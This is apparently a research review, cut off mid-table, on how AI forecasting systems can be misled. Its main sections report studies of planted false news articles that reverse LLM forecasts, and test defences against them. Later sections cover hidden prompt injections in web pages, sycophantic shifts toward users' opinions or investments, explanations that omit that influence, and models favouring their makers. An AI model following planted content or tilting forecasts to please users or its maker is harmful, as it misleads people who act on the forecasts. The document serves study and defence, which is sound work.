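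Both measles results can be right, because the November figure counts how often forecasts were too low, while a few enormously high forecasts can largely determine an average score. Together, the results are good evidence that language models' long-range percentile forecasts are unreliable for fast-growing quantities. The evidence is mixed on whether better models make the problem worse.

### Why long-range records are thin

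Real long-range questions may mislead even a tester who is willing to wait for the answers. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (an essay on nunosempere.com) considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. Suppose that is the chance each year. Until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. A 20-year test would favour the wrong forecaster about two-thirds of the time. Even if the catastrophe happened once in 50 years, the average Brier scores would be almost the same (0.0196 for the forecaster who says 2% and 0.0200 for the one who says 0%).

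Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. A 2023 study found that human experts forecasting slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. But if only 8% of the events happened, assigning every event an 8% chance would have scored about the same.

Some outcomes, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity, would also come too late for anyone to use the score. A forecast of disaster may lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes a good forecast look wrong. Testers can instead ask the AI to predict what another group of forecasters will say in a year. Such a question resolves quickly, but it measures skill at predicting opinions, and the other group may be wrong.

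### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with good general records have failed most visibly on AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most others did, but it had scored 94% by September.

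Todd gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasts, including Todd's own, assumed it would partly return to its earlier pace. Todd also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a new benchmark can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of points each year will predict scores that are far too low.

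The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September and helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

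Some experts told Alexander that they see no problem with the forecasters' record, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20 and a single surprise can't prove a forecaster wrong. A surprise should still lower confidence in the forecasters, though not necessarily by enough to favour a rival. Suppose someone was 90% sure that forecasters who gave an event a 5% chance understood the subject better than a rival who gave it 30%. If the event then happened, that confidence should fall to 60%, because the event was six times as likely on the rival's view.

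These errors ran in the same direction, but many were not independent, since a single wrong assumption about the pace of progress could explain most of them. They are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than their number suggests. But the same assumption would also distort the next forecast about AI, and a good average score on questions about elections, wars and prices wouldn't reveal it.

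Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). People who predicted FrontierMath almost exactly for one year could still be badly wrong about it the next, which is a reason to keep separate records for different horizons as well as subjects.

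## How planted news changes AI forecasts

The tests described so far did not include attempts to mislead the forecaster. But the most accurate AI forecasters search the news, and someone with money at stake can publish a false report for them to find.

Someone who plants false news only has to know which question people are likely to ask. They don't need access to the forecasting system, or to know which model it uses or what it searches for. False announcements moved markets before AI forecasters existed. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, cite a fake takeover bid for Avon in 2015, which raised the company's share price by 20%, and a fake press release about Walmart in 2021, which raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% before Walmart denied it.

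Chatbots have already repeated false claims from the live web. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website naming himself the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists the episode as an AI incident. The chatbots were answering a factual question rather than making a forecast, and there was probably little else on the web about the subject. Two studies from September and November 2026 measured how planted articles change forecasts.

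### Two steps from article to forecast

A planted article can change a forecast only if the system retrieves it and the model then follows it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) separates the same two steps for AI-written research reports. Retrieving an article doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulation of Bitcoin trading, 69% of the items an AI trader retrieved were false, but only about 27% of its decisions changed.

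Both forecasting studies mainly report the reversal rate, which is the share of initially opposing forecasts that switch to the article's side. This rate doesn't measure how far forecasts move. If an article supports Yes, a rise from 45% to 55% counts as a reversal, but a rise from 5% to 45% does not.

Some forecasts change sides without any planted article, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The overall reversal rate is therefore

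r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of runs that retrieve the article, a is the reversal rate when they do, and b is the rate when they don't. Suppose a system finds the article in 20% of runs, and the reversal rate is 80% with the article and 20% without it. The overall rate is 32%, but half of those reversals happened in runs that never found the article.

Researchers estimate b, the floor, by running the forecaster again with nothing added or by looking at runs in which it didn't find the article. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that 12% of one system's forecasts changed sides between two ordinary runs. Zhang and Stadie found that 17% of stock forecasts opposing the article's direction reversed in repeat runs.

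Adding any article on a subject might also move a forecast, regardless of its content. To measure this, Lu and Zhang added five articles per question that gave equal weight to both sides. Zhang and Stadie replaced the planted article with a genuine news article.

### Tests on small open models

Lu and Zhang based their forecasters on Halawi and colleagues' design, using freely available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, two-thirds of them originally from Polymarket. The forecasters searched a private archive of 17.4 million news articles and could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. The researchers added their planted articles to this archive and did not publish them.

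In the simplest system, adding one planted article that argued for Yes moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Five planted articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. Five neutral articles also moved 30% of such forecasts above 50%, so the content of the planted articles accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The researchers didn't test the effect of adding just one neutral article, but 12% of forecasts changed sides in repeat runs, which suggests that the content of one planted article also accounts for well below 56 points.

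They tested a second system, built on the same model, that had instructions to rely on base rates and a stricter filter for relevant articles. Its Brier scores show that the damage depended on which way the articles pushed:

| Articles added to the second system | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.184 |
| Five neutral articles | 0.227 |
| Five opposing the system's original forecast | 0.372 |
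| Five arguing for Yes | 0.432 |
| Five arguing for No | 0.177 |

Articles opposing the original forecast doubled the score, although neutral articles alone raised it by almost a quarter as much. Articles arguing for No slightly improved the score, even though they reversed 65% of the forecasts that had been above 50%. Only 15% of the events happened, so moving forecasts towards No usually made them more accurate. A forecaster's score can therefore improve even when someone manipulates its forecasts.

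These systems were poor forecasters even before the attack. Always forecasting the 15% base rate would have earned a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of them, and the market prices scored 0.074. Reading genuine news worsened the plainest system's score from 0.159 to 0.250, because its probabilities tended to rise with the number of articles it read. When asked whether the football club Nice would win the 2025–26 French league, it forecast 25%, while the market price implied 1%. Five planted articles raised its forecast to 85%, but the 25% was already unreliable. The study is good evidence that planted news can move weak forecasters, but much weaker evidence about the systems that compete with professionals.

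The publisher's name made no difference. The same articles moved forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether they were attributed to a major news agency, an obscure website or an outlet common in the archive. But these systems reduce each article to bullet points before forecasting, and the bullet points may often have left out the publisher's name. A system that keeps the name might respond differently.

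The second system was better calibrated than the plainest one, but planted articles moved its forecasts more. Its calibration error without planted articles was 0.242, compared with 0.343 for the plainest system. Five articles arguing for Yes moved its forecasts by 22 points more than neutral articles did, compared with 18 points for the plainest system. Lu and Zhang attribute the larger shift to the second system's stricter filter. On a relevance scale from 1 to 6, the planted articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, so the filter discarded mostly genuine news. Planted articles then made up about three-quarters of what the second system read, compared with about two-fifths for the plainest one. This explanation is plausible, but the two systems also had different instructions, and the study didn't test the filter separately.

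### Larger models that have read the article

When Sarfati and colleagues inserted misleading articles, Eternis' small forecasting model followed them on 84% of 489 questions. One might expect larger models to be harder to mislead.

Zhang and Stadie tested how planted news changes the forecasts of five models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They wrote 183 questions about share prices over one or five days, such as whether Disney's would rise or fall, and took 308 resolved yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. Each question came with an archive of genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast date and one planted article.

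In the first part of the experiment, the researchers put the article at the top of the five passages the model read. This measures only the second step, whether the model follows an article it has seen. The reversal rate was 82% on stock questions and 74% on yes-or-no questions. Rates for individual models ranged from 75% to 97% on stock questions, but only from 73% to 77% for the four models tested on yes-or-no questions. By topic, the rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports.

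These rates are far above the floor, which was 17% to 20% for stocks and 5% for the yes-or-no questions. The stock floor is higher partly because many stock forecasts were close to zero, so a tiny change could turn a predicted rise into a fall. The stock result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept a planted article only if it moved another model's forecast in the intended direction. They didn't require this for the yes-or-no questions.

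Genuine articles in the same position changed about a third as many decisions as planted ones. On stocks, where a decision could be up, down or too small a move to act on, genuine articles changed 22% of decisions and planted articles changed 64%. On the yes-or-no questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. So adding just any new document would not have had the same effect as adding a planted article. The comparison doesn't show that models trust false news more than equally important true news, because the genuine articles were ordinary stories from the same weeks. One planted article falsely reported that regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion, and a true report of such a fine should change a forecast.

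Genuine news can also mislead a forecaster when it covers only one side. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) studied 111 prediction markets related to Ukraine and found that English-language news biased models' forecasts about territory, which were wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A model that already knew the outcomes had the same error rate when it read this news, which suggests that the bias came mainly from the articles.

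### Why models follow false reports

The models could not reliably tell planted articles from real ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the planted articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. Given 1,000 articles of which one was false, a model with these error rates would probably catch the false one but would also flag about 460 genuine ones. The models could detect some difference, because when told that exactly one of five passages was false, they picked the right one 94% of the time, but a forecaster isn't normally told whether any of its sources are false.

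The models also usually didn't raise doubts while forecasting. When a model made a single forecast after one search, 95% of its explanations cited the false event as a reason for the forecast, and only 6% questioned whether the event was real. A general warning wasn't enough to prevent this, since the instructions already told the models that evidence might be unreliable and asked them to weigh it critically.

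Models are harder to mislead in some other tasks. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false web pages could make 13 models recommend a particular product or service. Although the first search always returned the false pages, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to only 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. One likely reason is that a model already knows many established products from its training but knows nothing about an event that supposedly happened yesterday.

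### When the system does its own searching

In the second part of the experiment, Zhang and Stadie added the planted article to the archive and let each system search as usual. The five simple designs each make one forecast from a handful of passages. On stock questions, four of them found the article in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which combines keyword search with search by meaning, found it in 15%.

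The researchers also rebuilt two more elaborate systems from their published descriptions. One was Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which Stadie helped to develop, and the other was xAI's Grok system for ForecastBench. The first uses ten agents and the second makes eight separate forecasts, and each agent or forecast can search up to six times. Because they search so widely, both found the article in about 90% of runs. The table gives the reversal rates, with the share of runs that found the article in brackets:

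| Topic | Floor | Best simple design | Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | Rebuilt Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17–20% | 33% (17%) | 33% (88%) | 41% (90%) |
| Sports | 5% | 16% (23%) | 22% (88%) | 26% (85%) |
| Politics | 5% | 31% (33%) | 63% (98%) | 74% (97%) |
| Economic releases | 5% | 30% (28%) | 46% (89%) | 57% (83%) |

The 5% floor is an average across all three topics, and every floor comes from the simple design. Random reversals are probably rarer in the rebuilt systems because they average several forecasts. The researchers also ran a system that takes the median of eight forecasts. When they ran it twice without a planted article, only 9% of its opposed stock forecasts reversed between the two runs.

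The simple design and the rebuilt AIA Forecaster both had a 33% reversal rate on stocks, but for different reasons. The simple design seldom found the planted article, so more than half of its reversals were probably random. The AIA Forecaster nearly always found it, and the article probably caused most of its reversals. The effect of planted news is much clearer on politics, where the rebuilt systems had reversal rates of 63% and 74%, far above the floor set by random reversals.

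A system can find the article without every part of it reading the article. When the researchers placed the article in the first search results for all eight of the Grok system's forecasts, the system reversed 93% of opposed stock forecasts. Multiplying this by the 90% of runs that found the article gives an expected reversal rate above 80%, but the actual rate was 41%. A run counts as having found the article even if only one of the eight forecasts retrieved it, and the other seven can then outweigh that one. On politics, the same multiplication gives 75%, close to the observed 74%, perhaps because more of the eight forecasts found the article.

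Reading more news also weakens the effect of a planted article. Each agent in the rebuilt systems read about 22 passages, while a simple design read five. When researchers placed the article in its search results, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that the article opposed. The simple designs reversed 80% using the same three models. Most of the reduction came from the extra reading, and averaging the ten agents' forecasts added little. But with Grok 4.20 as its model, the AIA Forecaster reversed 96%. A system's design therefore gives little protection if its model accepts almost anything it reads.

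The AIA Forecaster uses a supervisor model to review its agents' reasoning. In 29% of runs with the article placed in the search results, the supervisor's review flagged that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor's forecast replaced the agents' forecast in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes were towards the outcome the planted article supported.

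### Longer horizons

Planted articles had less effect on forecasts further ahead. Zhang and Stadie tested this with ForecastBench questions about 37 shares, placing the article in the material each system read:

| System | Reversal rate, 7 days ahead | Reversal rate, 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple designs | 72% | 54% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 53% | 38% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 95% | 39% |

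With so few shares, only the Grok system's fall is clearly larger than its margin of error. Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern on their 57 Metaculus questions, which tend to have longer horizons. Five articles opposing the original forecast reversed 53% of forecasts on these questions, compared with 72% on Polymarket questions. The Metaculus questions also had more detailed rules for settling them, so the horizon may not be the only cause.

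The effect is weaker at 30 days but still serious. People are likely to act soonest on short-range forecasts, and there is less time to expose a false report before a seven-day forecast does harm.

### Two articles that point in opposite directions

Someone might want to make a forecast useless without caring which way it moves. To test this, Zhang and Stadie gave the simple designs two planted articles on each of 41 stock questions, one suggesting the price would rise and the other suggesting it would fall. They expected the models to become less certain and move their forecasts towards zero.

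With two opposing planted articles, the typical forecast was nearly twice as large as with none. The share of forecasts too small to act on, which for most five-day questions meant a move of less than 1.5%, fell from 68% to 31%, about the same as with one article. Forecasts followed the first article's direction 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

In one case, a model forecast that Texas Instruments shares would rise 0.6% over five days. The researchers then added two false reports, one of a large supply deal with Apple and one of a government lawsuit against the company. The model forecast a 4.0% rise when the deal was listed first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit was listed first. Across all the questions, forecasts were about nine percentage points more likely to follow an article when it was listed first, so the content usually mattered more than the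 order.

The failure to hedge may be partly justified. A company can sign a deal and face a lawsuit on the same day, so the reports could both be true, and the larger event might justify a large forecast. The models also had to give a single expected return, so they could not state a wider range. But the order of the search results should not turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The models also mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, yet none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction.

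The rebuilt AIA Forecaster did somewhat better because the forecasts of agents that believed different articles partly cancelled each other out. Even so, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on when both articles were present, compared with 76% when neither was.

### Why average accuracy hid the harm

Someone who checks only a forecaster's average accuracy could miss this kind of manipulation altogether. On the 183 stock questions, the simple designs predicted the right direction 48% of the time without planted articles and 52% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. Zhang and Stadie then separated the questions by whether the planted article had pointed in the right direction:

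| Questions | Right without the article | Right with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| All 183 questions | 48% | 52% |

The average barely changed because the articles happened to point in the right direction about half the time, so the large loss when they were wrong cancelled out the large gain when they were right. Accuracy on ForecastBench's stock questions followed the same pattern, falling from 51% to 27% when the article was wrong and rising from 59% to 88% when it was right.

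The forecaster's accuracy had come to depend on the attacker's. If the attacker is right on a share h of the questions, and the forecaster responds as it did in this test, its accuracy will be

0.86 × h + 0.15 × (1 − h)

If the outcomes an attacker pushes happen half the time, accuracy stays at about 50%. If the attacker pushes unlikely outcomes that happen only 20% of the time, accuracy would fall to 29%, which would be much easier to notice. This is why the Brier score rose sharply when Lu and Zhang pushed forecasts towards Yes on questions where only 15% of events happened.

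The original stock forecasts were no better than coin flips, so they had little accuracy to lose. The harm is that an attacker can now choose whether they predict a rise or a fall. For example, if the attacker has already bought a share and makes the forecasts predict a rise, investors who follow them may push up the price. The attacker can then sell at a profit, even if the share later falls.

A real attacker would also probably target a few valuable questions rather than a whole test. Suppose a planted article raises one forecast from 20% to 80% and the event doesn't happen. The squared error on that question rises from 0.04 to 0.64, but the average Brier score over 1,000 questions rises by only 0.0006, which is too little to notice. Someone who acted on the 80% forecast may still have lost a great deal.

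### From test archives to the live web

The two rebuilt systems retrieve the article in about 90% of runs, but this is the finding least certain to apply outside the laboratory. Each of Zhang and Stadie's archives held only about 2,900 to 4,500 short passages. A new page on the live web competes with far more material, and Zhang and colleagues note that a search engine may not return it. Heavy genuine coverage may also keep a false report from being retrieved. Zhang and Stadie's planted articles reached the model in only 5% of runs on questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, because many genuine price reports ranked above them.

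But a larger archive is not necessarily safe. Lu and Zhang's systems retrieved 84% of the planted articles from an archive of 17.4 million. They made six searches for each question and took up to 20 results, while most of the simple designs in the other study searched once and kept five passages. The amount a system reads may therefore matter as much as the size of the archive. FutureSearch's system used 212 sources for its forecast about colds, so it would have many chances to find a false report but also plenty of other evidence to weigh against it.

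The rebuilt systems also lacked the companies' own web search and the ability to run code, and the companies may have unpublished safeguards. The archives were frozen, so nobody could deny or correct a false report. On the live web, a forecaster that searched a few hours later might find a denial. These differences mostly suggest that the tests overstate the danger, but the attackers in both studies were also fairly weak, since they got no feedback from the forecasting systems and didn't tailor their articles to them.

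The result for the second step is more likely to hold outside the laboratory because it doesn't depend on how a search engine ranks pages. Models from five companies followed most of the planted articles they read, on several topics and in news from different months of 2026. Zhang and Stadie did not test the attack on the live web because that would have required publishing false financial news. Neither study therefore shows how often a planted article would reach a commercial forecaster, or whether anyone has already changed a real forecast this way.

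## Defences against planted news and other ways to influence a forecast

Models follow most of the planted articles they read, so a defence has to keep them away from the model or limit how much any one of them can change the final forecast. Lu and Zhang tested three defences on their small open models, and Zhang and Stadie tested two on larger ones. All five worked against the original attack, but modest changes to it overcame each of them.

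### Lists of accepted publishers

The simplest defence is to read only publishers on an approved list. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their archive. Five planted articles from obscure sites reversed 74% of opposing forecasts without the list and 14% with it, which is about the share that change sides in repeat runs.

Without an attack, the forecaster's Brier score was almost the same with the list (0.248) as without it (0.250). This is only weak evidence that a list doesn't reduce accuracy, because reading genuine news had made this forecaster worse, so reading less of it was unlikely to do much harm. A list might hurt a better forecaster more. For example, a list of frequent English-language publishers would probably exclude the Amharic election results that one of the best systems used.

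Blocking known bad sites is less strict, but false claims can reappear on other sites. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes tests of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product for this problem. In March 2025, a third of the chatbots' answers repeated false claims spread by a network of about 150 pro-Russian sites. By May, some chatbots had stopped citing the network, but they still repeated Russian disinformation and cited other unreliable sites. The tests used questions about current events, not forecasts.

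### Removing passages that look false

Lu and Zhang also tried filtering articles by perplexity, which measures how hard a text's wording is for a language model to predict. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing from at each step. The planted articles, which a language model had written, had a typical perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that wrongly discarded 5% of genuine articles caught every planted one. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a text is true, so the filter would also tend to discard accurate reports written by AI.

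Zhang and Stadie used the forecasting model itself to judge whether each of the five retrieved passages was fabricated. The model judged each passage separately, given the forecast date, and then made its forecast using only the passages it hadn't judged fabricated. In 5% of cases no passages were left, so it forecast from the question alone.

The filter removed 99.7% of the planted articles and cut the reversal rate on stock questions from 74% to 23%. Most of the remaining reversals were probably random, since the baseline reversal rate for these questions is 17% to 20%. On ForecastBench's stock questions, the filter also eliminated the 25-point loss of accuracy from planted articles that pointed to the wrong answer.

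But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles that the researchers had added for comparison. A model's training ends before the events it has to judge. It can notice when a report contradicts something it learned in training, such as the name of a company's founder, but it can't use that knowledge to check whether a lawsuit was filed last Tuesday. A true report and an invented one could even have identical wording, so the model may need outside evidence to tell them apart, such as court records, company announcements or other reporters' accounts.

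Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that AI systems should look for such evidence, as human fact-checkers do. In 60 invented scenarios, 19 models had to decide whether to pass on information from a misleading document to a user. Without protection, they passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. This fell to between 3% and 77% when they were given a fact-check, and to between 0% and 32% when they were also given a warning about the source. The test didn't involve forecasting. Schlichtkrull also notes that published fact-checks may not exist when a claim first appears. A planted article is likely to do the most damage to a short-range forecast during that period.

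### Separate forecasts from separate parts of the news

Partitioning is meant to limit the influence of the false reports that the system does read. Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight parts, had each of eight runs search only its own part, and used the median of the eight forecasts. Suppose the runs give 20%, 22%, 25%, 28%, 30%, 31%, 35% and 40%. The median and the mean are both about 29%. If a planted article raises the first forecast to 95%, the median rises only to 30.5%, while the mean rises to 38%.

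| Defence | Reversal rate without it | Reversal rate with it | Decisions it changed when nothing was attacked | Decisions a plain repeat run changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioning | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

The fall from 82% to 14% overstates how much partitioning would usually help, because the undefended system had the article in all eight runs and the defended system had it in only one. When the systems did their own searching on ForecastBench questions, a simple design without the defence had a reversal rate of only 22%, and partitioning again lowered it to 14%.

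Lu and Zhang tested a similar defence that makes one forecast from each article, plus one without any articles, and takes the median. A single planted article reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, compared with 56% without the defence. The defence also improved the Brier score when there was no attack, from 0.250 to 0.222, because the forecaster's probabilities no longer rose with the number of articles it read.

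Partitioning limits the influence of a scoop whether it is true or false. If only one outlet has reported a genuine event, only one run has access to the report, and that run has little effect on the median. In Zhang and Stadie's test, partitioning reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

The last two columns of the table show the defences' effects on ordinary days. Filtering changed about 9% of decisions and partitioning about 12%, beyond the changes seen when the forecaster was simply run again. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, but the stock forecasts were no better than coin flips even without them. A forecaster that benefits more from the news could lose more accuracy under these defences.

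Suppose an attacker targets one of 1,000 questions. Filtering all 1,000 would change about 90 decisions beyond the usual random changes, and would prevent at most one reversal by the attacker. Filtering may still be worthwhile if a lot of money depends on the attacked question.

Zhang and Stadie also combined the defences by filtering the passages within each of the eight parts. A single planted article then reversed 11% of opposing forecasts, close to the 9% that reversed in repeat runs. The combination also withstood modified attacks that had overcome one defence or the other, but a stronger attack raised the reversal rate to 18%. Even without an attack, the combination discarded 39% of the genuine passages and raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%. It needed 48 model calls per question instead of one.

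Partitioning also requires control of the archive. A company that searches the open web can't divide a search engine's index into parts, so of these two defences it can use only the filter. The published designs of Bridgewater's and xAI's systems include no defence of this kind, though the companies may have some they haven't described.

Both teams suggest further defences that they didn't test. Lu and Zhang recommend signed news feeds or verified web domains, together with confirmation from several independent sources. Zhang and Stadie propose a rule that gives less weight to an event reported by only one source. The rule would need no extra model calls in the AIA Forecaster, whose supervisor already flags some such events. But it would make the system slower to respond to genuine news, which often starts with a single report.

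### Fake sites that a user passes on

Researchers can't add articles to the indexes that commercial systems search. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a forecasting benchmark, got around this by publishing false news on a real website and linking to it in the question. The user claimed to have found breaking news there and asked the system to look for more sources before predicting.

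In July 2025, researchers tested AI research agents with fake web pages on five questions, including who would win the 2026 Formula 1 championship and when a ceasefire would break down. Each page supported an unlikely answer, such as Jim Walden, the candidate with the lowest betting odds, for second place in the New York mayoral election. Agents from OpenAI, Doubao and Qwen followed the fake page in all five scenarios, even though they also consulted other sources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research was never misled and did not cite the site. The researchers suggest that Google may have better information about which sites are trustworthy.

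The trial shows that some commercial products could be misled, but not how often. The researchers revised pages that failed, and they reported no comparison with a harmless link or a repeat run. The user's apparent trust in the site may also have influenced the answers. Five scenarios are too few to show that Gemini was safe, since a system misled by such pages 45% of the time would still not be misled in any of the five about one time in 20. Because the user supplied the link, the trial didn't test whether the systems would have found the site themselves.

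### Instructions hidden in web pages

A web page can contain a command rather than false information, such as one telling any AI that reads it to give a high probability. This is called indirect prompt injection, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines as outside content whose instructions influence a system even though their source has no authority over it. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's text together. According to *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), web agents have no reliable way to treat the request as instructions and the page as information.

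Some commercial products check retrieved pages for hidden commands. Schlichtkrull points out that these checks don't catch false statements that contain no command, so passing a test of one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

There appears to be no published test of how instructions hidden in web pages affect an AI forecaster's probabilities. The closest is *TradeTrap* (2025), which tested AI trading agents. After the researchers inserted hostile instructions directly into the agents' prompts, one type of agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at times put nearly all its money into a single position. Another traded about as often as before but made worse decisions. The test shows the damage such instructions can do when they succeed, but not whether they would succeed from a web page.

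### Leading questions and the user's opinion

Users can influence a forecast without intending to. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and a question's wording can reveal which answer the user expects. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models with questions that suggest an answer, such as "This is B, right?" when the correct answer is A. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that negated questions can also encourage a model to agree with the user.

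Neither paper tests forecasts, and there seems to be no published test of how leading wording affects them. Fluri and colleagues tested rewording, but not wording meant to push the model towards an answer. Researchers could adapt the design of *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which gives a model the same information either as a fact or as something that "someone said", and asks for a probability each time.

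Users can partly protect themselves against the effect of leading questions by asking the question both ways. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "The minister will resign, won't she?" and 55% to "The minister will stay, won't she?" The second answer implies a 45% chance of resignation. If each wording raised the probability of the answer it suggested by the same amount, averaging 60% and 45% removes the bias and gives a forecast of 52.5%.

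*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models shift their forecasts towards users' opinions and financial interests. It asked nine models for probabilities with and without a statement of the user's view or investment. The score is the average shift towards the user, as a percentage of the largest possible shift. For example, if a forecast rises from 40% to 46% because the user expects the event, it has moved 6 of a possible 60 points and scores 10. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest score, 9, and the most easily swayed model scored 35. A score of 35 is equivalent to moving the forecast in the example from 40% to 61%.

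Phan and colleagues chose the test's seven forecasting questions because they had produced shifts, so these scores probably overstate the usual effect. They also tested chat models, not full forecasting systems. If a system passes only the question itself to its search agents, its forecast might shift less.

A model can reasonably move its forecast somewhat towards a user's view, because the user may have relevant information. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to separate this from sycophancy by comparing the model's probability when the prompt contains no opinion, an unnamed third party's opinion, or the user's own. If the user's opinion moves the forecast further than the same opinion from someone equally well informed, the extra movement is probably sycophancy.

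When a user's suggestion has influenced a model's forecast, the model's explanation is unlikely to reveal it. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), models forecast how conversations such as negotiations would turn out, and only 1.5% of their explanations mentioned relying on the user's suggestion. It is safer for users not to mention their opinions or investments when asking for a forecast.

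### A market price moved by a trader

A trader can influence an AI forecaster without publishing anything if the forecaster uses market prices. Buying enough contracts on an event raises their price, and a forecaster that copies or partly relies on that price then raises its probability. If the forecast is a weighted average with 60% weight on the price, pushing the price up by 20 points raises the forecast by 12 points.

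A trader trying to push up the price in a prediction market has to spend enough to outweigh others who think the price is too high and can profit by selling. This is cheaper in a market with little trading. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study when a wealthy trader with a biased view can distort an election market, and for how long. The simulated traders are not AI forecasters that read the market price.

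No published test appears to have given an AI forecaster a manipulated market price. Researchers could easily run one without touching a real market. They could give a system the same question with the true price and with prices 10 or 20 points higher and lower, then measure how much of the difference appears in the forecast. A system with web access might look up the true price, so the test should record whether it does.

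Lu and Zhang suggest comparing an AI's forecasts with market prices or crowd forecasts to detect problems. This helps against planted news only if the attack has not affected the market too. If traders believed the same false report, or the attacker also bought contracts, the price will seem to confirm the manipulated forecast.

### An owner with a stake in the answer

The company that runs a forecaster can influence it more directly than any outsider, by training it, writing its instructions, choosing its sources or adjusting its final forecast. An investment firm may own shares whose price its forecasts affect, and an AI developer has a stake in forecasts about its own products. The bias can also be unintentional, since training may leave a model biased towards its maker.

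*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models judge controversies involving their own makers more leniently than those involving other companies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means always favouring the maker and never its rivals, xAI's models scored 0.15. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models disclose the conflict of interest when they give an estimate that affects their own maker. Neither paper compares forecasts with outcomes, and there appears to be no published test of whether an AI forecaster's owner influences its forecasts.

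Testers could ask models from several companies the same questions about each company, such as whether it will release a product on time. If a model's forecasts are more optimistic than the others' about its own maker but not about the maker's rivals, that suggests bias. The optimism might also come from better information about the maker, so testers would need to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The test could still miss an owner who interferes with forecasts on only a few valuable questions.

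### What a robustness test should report

The three studies of false news differ in how much a reader can learn from them:

| | Zeng and colleagues | Lu and Zhang | Zhang and Stadie |
|---|---|---|---|
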